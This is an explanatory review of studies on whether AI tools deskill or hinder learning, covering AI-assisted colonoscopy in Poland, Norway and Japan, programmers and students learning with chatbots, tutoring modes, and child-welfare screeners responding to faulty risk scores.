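In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then inspects the lining while drawing the tube back. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, which are growths that sometimes turn into cancer, and can remove them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or to die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel.

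Computer-aided detection analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth, sometimes also playing a sound. The doctor decides whether the box marks something real. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so detection depends on how thoroughly the doctor exposes the lining. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

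### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the roughly three months before and after they introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial called ACCEPT, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

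Before they began using AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

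The adenomas the doctors no longer found were probably small. They found as many advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal ones) per colonoscopy as before, and 6 cancers before the AI and 8 after it. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique is somewhat reassured by the cancer figures, because cancers and large growths are easier to see. But 14 cancers are too few to show much about whether cancer detection changed.

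On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies. This was higher than the rate on days without AI, but both rates were below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Comparing only the days with and without AI would therefore suggest that the AI helped, and would miss the decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the randomised trials may have had a similar problem. If using AI made the doctors in those trials worse on their unaided patients, the trials exaggerated its benefit.

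### Other reasons for the fall

Patients in the later period included more men (45 per cent against 38), who have adenomas more often, but they were also younger (median age 59 against 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the odds ratio. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in more than a third of cases, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded factors.

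Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more growths. The rise probably overstates the extra work, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not the screening ones the centres had stopped doing. But patients from further down a waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether anyone was rushing.

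The low detection rate on days with AI, 25.3 per cent, gives some support to these explanations. If the doctors had only become worse at noticing growths on the screen, the AI's boxes should have made up for it. The low rate suggests instead either that the patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors brought less of the bowel into the camera's view. This evidence is weak because many studies of routine practice find that AI adds little to detection.

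The fall also varied widely between centres. One centre dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and another from 29.4 to 21.0, while the other two went from 21.7 to 20.9 and from 22.9 to 19.0. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drift back towards the average. That could explain why the best centre fell the most, but it should also have raised the figures at the weaker centres, which fell slightly. The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Because so few doctors account for most of the change, something particular to them or their patients could have produced it.

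### Lost skill or lower attention

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because these doctors still got plenty of practice, doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a real skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked unaided. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish paper. They expect doctors with a reliable detector to spend less effort scanning each frame and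 more on exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear.

The Polish figures cannot show which of these happened. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, has said that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The distinction matters because a reminder or a checklist might restore attention within a day, but a lost skill would need retraining.

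### Norway, after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that looked 5 millimetres across or more, rather than counting adenomas.

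| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and neither group changed significantly once it was gone. Between the first and last phases, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

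The inexperienced group's rate was higher in the last phase, at 36.3 per cent, mostly because the doctors' shares of the work had changed. Three doctors with low or middling rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If all seven had done the same share as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for differences between the doctors, which is why its odds ratio is close to 1. The group's last-phase colonoscopies also took place an average of 17 months after those of the first phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some harm from the AI.

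Ordinary learning is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, but the AI did not raise their detection rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly. A doctor who pays little attention to the boxes is unlikely to come to depend on them, so the Norwegian result may show what happens to experienced doctors who never relied much on the AI.

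The odds ratios in the table also do not adjust for changes in the patients. The share of the experienced doctors' patients having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11 to 8 per cent. Such patients have polyps about twice as often as those who come with symptoms, so this change could have slightly lowered the final rate even if the doctors were as good as before.

### Three years with AI in Japan

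*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report on the same study, gives detection rates of 40.5 per cent with AI and 32.4 per cent without.

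To look for deskilling, the researchers tracked the unaided colonoscopies with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when the doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor doesn't. They compared the score with limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance. Doctors whose adenoma detection rates had been at least 25 per cent before they used the AI did better than the acceptable limit. The other doctors' scores stayed between the two limits, which the researchers describe as no significant change.

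An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists" (CADe is computer-aided detection). It acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI, and that the study covered one hospital and no beginners. The editorial is less reliable on the Polish study. It says the fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 were veterans.

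Henry and East object that the Japanese doctors seemed to find more of the dangerous growths without AI. They point to more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without AI, and higher rates of large adenomas. They suggest that the AI's boxes may draw a doctor's attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. If so, a stable adenoma detection rate would not be very reassuring, because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

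*Reply to Henry and East*, from the Japanese team, argues that the numbers were small and that the growths in question were large enough to see without help (the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres). It attributes the difference to unmeasured differences between the patients. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8 per cent without AI and 0.7 per cent with it, but its counts of 31 and 16 cancers, with 2,356 patients in each group, come to 1.3 and 0.7 per cent. The percentages fit the counts only if they are shares of something other than patients, most likely of the growths found. In that case, the AI group's percentages would be lower partly because its total included more small growths. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the groups were matched on only a few characteristics and could easily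 have differed in how many people had cancer to begin with.

The reply is more cautious than the editorial about deskilling itself. It reports no evidence of deskilling but says the studies so far differ too much for a definite conclusion. The Japanese study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and a gain from experience could offset a loss from relying on AI.

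### How far the results conflict

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced | 53, no beginners |
| What counts as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Use of AI | About three months | 69 to 312 colonoscopies per doctor | Up to three years |
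| AI still in routine use during the unaided work | Yes, on other days | No | Yes, in other rooms |
| Unaided detection | Fell | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI on other patients and fading after the AI is removed. That would reconcile the Norwegian results with the Polish ones, but not with those from Japan, where the AI stayed in use throughout. It would also mean that the danger is greatest just after an AI system fails. A brief dip would not be visible in the Norwegian figures, because they combine all the colonoscopies in the final phase.

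What each study counted may explain more. The fall in detection in Poland seems to have come from smaller adenomas, and the Norwegian measure leaves out any under 5 millimetres, so the same fall could have happened in Norway without showing up in the results.

The Polish and Norwegian results are also statistically closer than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12) overlaps the Polish one (0.53 to 0.89). The lower end of the Norwegian interval would mean a fall in detection from 28 to 23 per cent, which is large enough to matter to a hospital. The Norwegian data count against a fall as large as the best Polish estimate of 0.69. But a rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives p of about 0.07, so chance could explain it, and the estimates also measure different things. The two papers share an author, Yuichi Mori.

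Based on these studies, experienced doctors who use AI for a few months are unlikely to have a large and lasting loss of skill, but a modest or temporary loss is quite possible.

### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This would remove the problem of national changes that coincide with the AI's arrival. But a crossover works best for effects that wear off. If AI caused a lasting loss of skill, doctors who had it first would carry the loss into the period without it. It would therefore be safer to assign some doctors to AI and others to no AI for the whole trial, and to test both groups without AI before, during and immediately after it.

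The trial would have to be large. By the standard formula, it would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent, and about 3,400 for a fall from 28 to 25 per cent. The true numbers are higher because results from the same doctor are correlated. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase were enough to detect a change from 30 to 35 per cent, but the formula gives about 1,370. Their final samples of experienced doctors' colonoscopies were larger than planned but still smaller than 1,370.

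The researchers should record small and large adenomas separately, along with inspection time. They could also show the doctors recorded colonoscopies and ask them to point out the growths. Doctors who do as well as before on the recordings but find fewer growths in their own patients have probably kept the skill and are searching less carefully.

ACCEPT is unlikely to answer the question. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* expects the project to help show whether AI prevents bowel cancers and deaths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, says no randomised trial has yet shown this. But in the Polish centres, the same doctors treat patients on days with and without AI, so there is no comparison group of doctors who have not been exposed to it.

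### Practice with the AI switched off

Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, tells Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that it may not matter if doctors lose a skill that a machine reliably replaces. His example is the older ways of examining the heart that fell out of use after the stethoscope. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because its performance can get worse as conditions change, so it needs people who can supervise it for as long as it is in use. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided would have trouble noticing that the software had started to miss them.

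Professional guidance recognises that endoscopists need unaided skill but is vague about how they should keep it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* recommends that doctors be competent in standard procedures, avoid over-reliance, and keep monitoring their performance once they use AI. Siddique recounts that the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a recommendation in favour of AI in colonoscopy but made none after heavy public comment. She suggests that experts may need to practise with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice, in routine work or on a simulator, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, want the same for trainees.

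Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators, but the Polish study is weak support for scheduling practice without AI. Its doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, time without AI was not enough to prevent it, and scheduled practice would need to include something more, such as feedback on what the doctor had missed. If AI did not cause the fall, the study gives no reason to schedule such practice.

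There is a stronger case for another proposal from van de Sande and colleagues, which is to track each department's results with and without AI separately. In Poland, a single average for the months after the AI arrived would have been 24 per cent, and nobody could have seen from it that the rate was lower on days without AI. A hospital that keeps separate figures, and has a record from before it bought the system, can at least see a fall and start looking for the cause.

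## Programmers and students who learn with an assistant

The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but someone who has an assistant from the start may never gain the skill. This impaired skill formation is easier to test than deskilling, because researchers can choose a skill that people haven't learned and decide who learns it with an assistant. In most such experiments, people who had the assistant do the work learned less than people without AI. People who asked it for explanations or hints often did as well as those without AI, and sometimes better.

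### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once, such as carrying on with other work while it waits for data. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and retrieving records and dealing with any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

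Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, programmers who had used the chatbot scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But with 26 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, to 1.3, a very large one.

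There was little evidence that the chatbot saved time. Programmers who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The average probably understates the saving, because four people without the chatbot ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the chatbot group was significantly faster, partly because people without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main experiment.

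Shen did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has a stake in the results. The main finding is unwelcome to the company, so commercial interest is less likely to have produced it. The researchers also registered their main analysis in advance and published their notes on the screen recordings. However, Anthropic's summary points readers to the "learning modes" that it and its competitors offer, which the experiment did not test.

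### The skills that suffered

The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio, all of which Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising an AI that writes code. They left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less. A supervisor has to read the code to know what it will do and debug it to find out why it goes wrong. Concepts matter because code can pass a test and still use a library in a way that will cause trouble later.

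One of the errors in the experiment shows why this knowledge is useful. Trio requires the word "await" before certain functions. If a programmer or an AI leaves it out, Python prepares the function but never runs it, and the program may continue with only a warning. An online shop's software could fail to save a customer's order this way. A supervisor who has struggled with that warning before will probably recognise the cause, while someone who has never seen it can ask the AI for a repair but then depends on the AI for the diagnosis as well as the code.

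The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without the chatbot had more practice at debugging. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the chatbot group, and more of their errors involved Trio itself. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the comparison between types of question, and they did not control how many errors each person ran into. The quiz measured knowledge that supervisors need, but it did not test whether anyone could supervise an AI through a whole project.

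### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers who had the chatbot into six groups by how they used it.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
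| Asked it repeatedly to check or repair code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no chatbot. Those who had the chatbot write everything finished fastest. Some typed out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer but made no notable difference to their scores.

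The programmers chose how to use the chatbot, and their choices may have depended on what they already knew, so the table doesn't show that asking for explanations adds 30 points to a score. Someone who understands similar libraries can ask a precise question and then write the code, while someone who is lost is more likely to ask for one repair after another. That would explain why the people who asked for repairs were the slowest and scored the lowest. The groups are also very small, and the researchers defined them after watching the recordings.

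Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments, all with learners. The researchers had, for example, told the AI to withhold answers, given students written guidance, or required them to take notes. Four of the six interventions raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another experiment, students learned no more from a tutor designed to lead them through the work than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not improve. How people use an assistant therefore seems to affect what they learn, but changing their habits doesn't always help.

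### Fractions and reading after the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems, and one used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the questions. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the chatbot the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

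The table shows how people did on the last three questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original design | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with added controls | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI groups solved significantly fewer questions in all three experiments. They also skipped significantly more in the original fractions experiment and in the reading experiment, but not in the larger fractions experiment (p = 0.24).

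The original design had a flaw that made the AI look more harmful. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. For the next experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and based the exclusions on those results. They also gave the people without AI a panel of worked solutions to the easy problems, then removed it before the final three questions so that both groups lost something from the screen.

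With these controls, the gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6, so the flaw probably accounted for some of the original gap. Six points is the better estimate for fractions, and it is still a noticeable loss after about ten minutes with a chatbot.

In the larger experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, close to the results for people who never had AI. Those who had the chatbot but did not use it did best, solving 89 per cent.

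These groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. They may still have differed in motivation, since someone who wants to finish a survey quickly has good reason to ask for answers while they are available and to skip questions afterwards. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison may not show cause and effect.

They suggest that people who get answers immediately come to expect them, so working alone feels harder than before. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the people without AI had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves and seen the solution whenever they were wrong, while people who copied answers had missed that practice. Both explanations could be true. If skipped questions count as unsolved, the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in scores in each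 experiment. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would have helped separate the effect of missed practice from that of reduced persistence.

### A tutor that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*). A third group had only its usual materials. Everyone then took an exam on the same kinds of problem without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, which gave the students more reason to try.

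Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam, a loss that would reduce a class average of 60 marks to about 50. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice. The tutor largely prevented the loss in the exam, but the gain in practice did not carry over. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both chatbots were a success. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the students also misjudged how much they had learned.

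Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had help from teachers, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. The information from teachers may have made the tutor's explanations more accurate. But a chatbot can do harm without giving inaccurate answers. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, the chatbot had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

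A smaller experiment in an undergraduate statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026), also measured practice and unaided performance separately. Students with an unrestricted chatbot had the highest average in the last practice exercise, but students with a guided chatbot had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. The guided group also scored about 14 points more than each of the other groups in the final exam, although those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.13 against no chatbot and 0.09 against the unrestricted one).

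### When people keep what they gained

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In an experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. About half of the students could use ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored about 64 per cent and the others 56 per cent (p = 0.021). A week later, they were still ahead by 54 to 50 per cent, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

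The immediate gain may be partly due to cheating, because students in the ChatGPT group were more likely to break the rules during that test. Without the students who admitted cheating, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating on the test cannot explain the difference that remained then.

Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and the group with access spent slightly more time reading and searching and less time writing. The few who only had it do the work, probably six or seven students, handed in much better essays than students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote alone. This again compares people who chose how to use the AI, and one of the groups is almost too small to interpret.

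*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found similar evidence among customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more issues with the software. During outages, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because agents also improve through ordinary experience and the outages were not a planned test. But it comes from people doing their actual jobs, over a much longer period than the 35 minutes the programmers had.

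The results may differ partly because some kinds of help are easier to reuse. An agent who sees a good way to calm an angry customer can use it again with the next one, while the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next unless the learner also understands the method. The agents also saw how customers responded and repeatedly met similar problems, so each suggestion could serve as a worked example. A programmer who pasted in a solution for Trio had no later task to use it on, and the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible.

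The studies also differ in what people did with any time or effort they saved. Contractor and Reyes's students had a fixed period and spent nearly all of it on the assignment, with or without AI. They could also win money for correct answers on the tests. Liu and colleagues' participants were paid the same regardless of effort. A chatbot that explains things well may help students who keep studying for the full half hour but harm those who stop once they have something to hand in.

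Prior knowledge may also matter, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may find it easier to see why a suggested draft is better than their own. Contractor and Reyes also cite work by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton. Consultants without technical training could do data science with it but lost the ability when it was gone.

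AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations in 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected. Many of those studies used systems designed for teaching, or compared AI with something other than ordinary study, so the average is weak evidence of how a general-purpose chatbot affects a student who studies alone with it.

### Delayed learning and lasting loss

People who score low after one session with an assistant may still learn the material later. The programmers took their quiz minutes after first using Trio, and someone who used it at work for the next month might catch up. The harm would last only if they kept handing the same parts of the work to the assistant and never had a reason to learn them. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Liu and colleagues retested people later.

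A semester-long comparison found no such harm. UMass Amherst describes two sections of a university course, one with generative AI and one without. Students in both did equally well on paper exams that allowed neither notes nor AI. The sample was small, and many of the other results were self-reported.

The largest dataset suggests the opposite. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to work with a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high school students. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds. College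 students' relative time did not fall when they took a supervised test, which suggests that they saved time elsewhere by using AI.

On supervised questions about material students should have retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students had previously got half of the word problems right, they would now get about 43 per cent right, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to just under 50 per cent.

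These records do not show which students used a chatbot, and the students tested in 2025 were not the ones tested in 2020. Something else, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures, could also have made word problems harder relative to graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that success on the same kind of question rose sharply in unsupervised tests, which they think only AI can explain. That rise is good evidence that students use AI during tests, but weaker reading could still have contributed to the fall in supervised tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

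For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the least engagement by this measure and felt the least ownership of their essays. A brain has less to do when a chatbot supplies the text, so lower activity during the task is not evidence of lasting harm, though some people cite it as such. A final session, in which people swapped between writing with and without ChatGPT, tested for lasting effects more directly, but only 18 people took part.

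### Do learning modes help?

AI companies have responded to these concerns with versions of their chatbots that guide a student through the work. OpenAI has a study mode in ChatGPT, Anthropic has a learning mode in Claude, and Google has a feature called Guided Learning. OpenAI's version uses written instructions that tell the model to work in steps, check the student's understanding and offer practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* notes that these instructions may produce inconsistent results. OpenAI planned to build the behaviour into the models themselves later.

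OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics than students who used Google Search and YouTube without AI. In neuroscience, there was no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. These are early results from the company's own analysis.

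The comparison also leaves out the most useful group, students with ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary ChatGPT can raise scores compared with having no AI, so the microeconomics gain might have been just as large without study mode. Bastani and colleagues compared a guided chatbot, GPT Tutor, with an ordinary one, but GPT Tutor included help from the students' teachers that a general study mode doesn't have.

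The commercial modes seem to miss some of what a teacher would do. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three by hand on subjects ranging from quadratic equations to black holes. The modes spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve, so they could start at the wrong level. The study did not measure whether students learned less as a result. Google's LearnLM, a teaching model that is part of Guided Learning, did well in a trial in British schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), but human tutors checked its messages before students saw them. The tutors approved the vast majority without changes, but a student working alone would have nobody to catch the rest. The researchers say a longer study is needed to find out whether the benefits last.

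Even a good learning mode helps only while the student is using it. Liu and colleagues doubt that such tools will help more than marginally, because users will still be tempted to get a quick answer. A student with a deadline can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, and a junior programmer whose manager wants the feature today has a similar reason to. OpenAI and its research partners are running a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. It is meant to track persistence and motivation as well as test scores, so it could show whether students keep choosing slower help when they are free to ignore it.

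## Caseworkers and recruiters who judge people with a machine score

Some of the best evidence that people can resist a system's mistakes comes from child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who already knew their job when the system arrived. In 2016 and 2017, a fault made the computer tool show them wrong risk scores, and they often departed from those scores. In an experiment with recruiters, by contrast, people with a more accurate AI made no better decisions than people with a weaker one. Both studies are several years old and concern statistical predictions about people, not generated text.

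### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children a year, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). A call screener hears the caller's account, looks up the family in county records, and recommends whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed hundreds of facts from those records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether each child will be the subject of another report and whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and the highest result becomes the score. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still close it without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

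The fault made some database queries return zero instead of the true figure. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports linked to open investigations, because screeners had no choice about those. That left 11,802 reports.

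Screeners treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply obeying the tool. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30 per cent if it was not. They seem to have chosen well, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

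The screeners did take the tool into account. Before they had it, they sent investigators 58 per cent of the reports it would have flagged, and afterwards they sent 71 per cent of flagged reports. The share of all reports sent for investigation stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county can investigate only a limited number of families.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners sent 66 per cent of all flagged reports for investigation and 57 per cent of those with a mistaken flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. If the 57 per cent comes from about that many reports, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 to 72 per cent, so the difference may be due to chance.

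The follow-up also contains tentative evidence of automation bias. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01), and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Screeners may have corrected low scores more readily because they could do so freely, but needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report.

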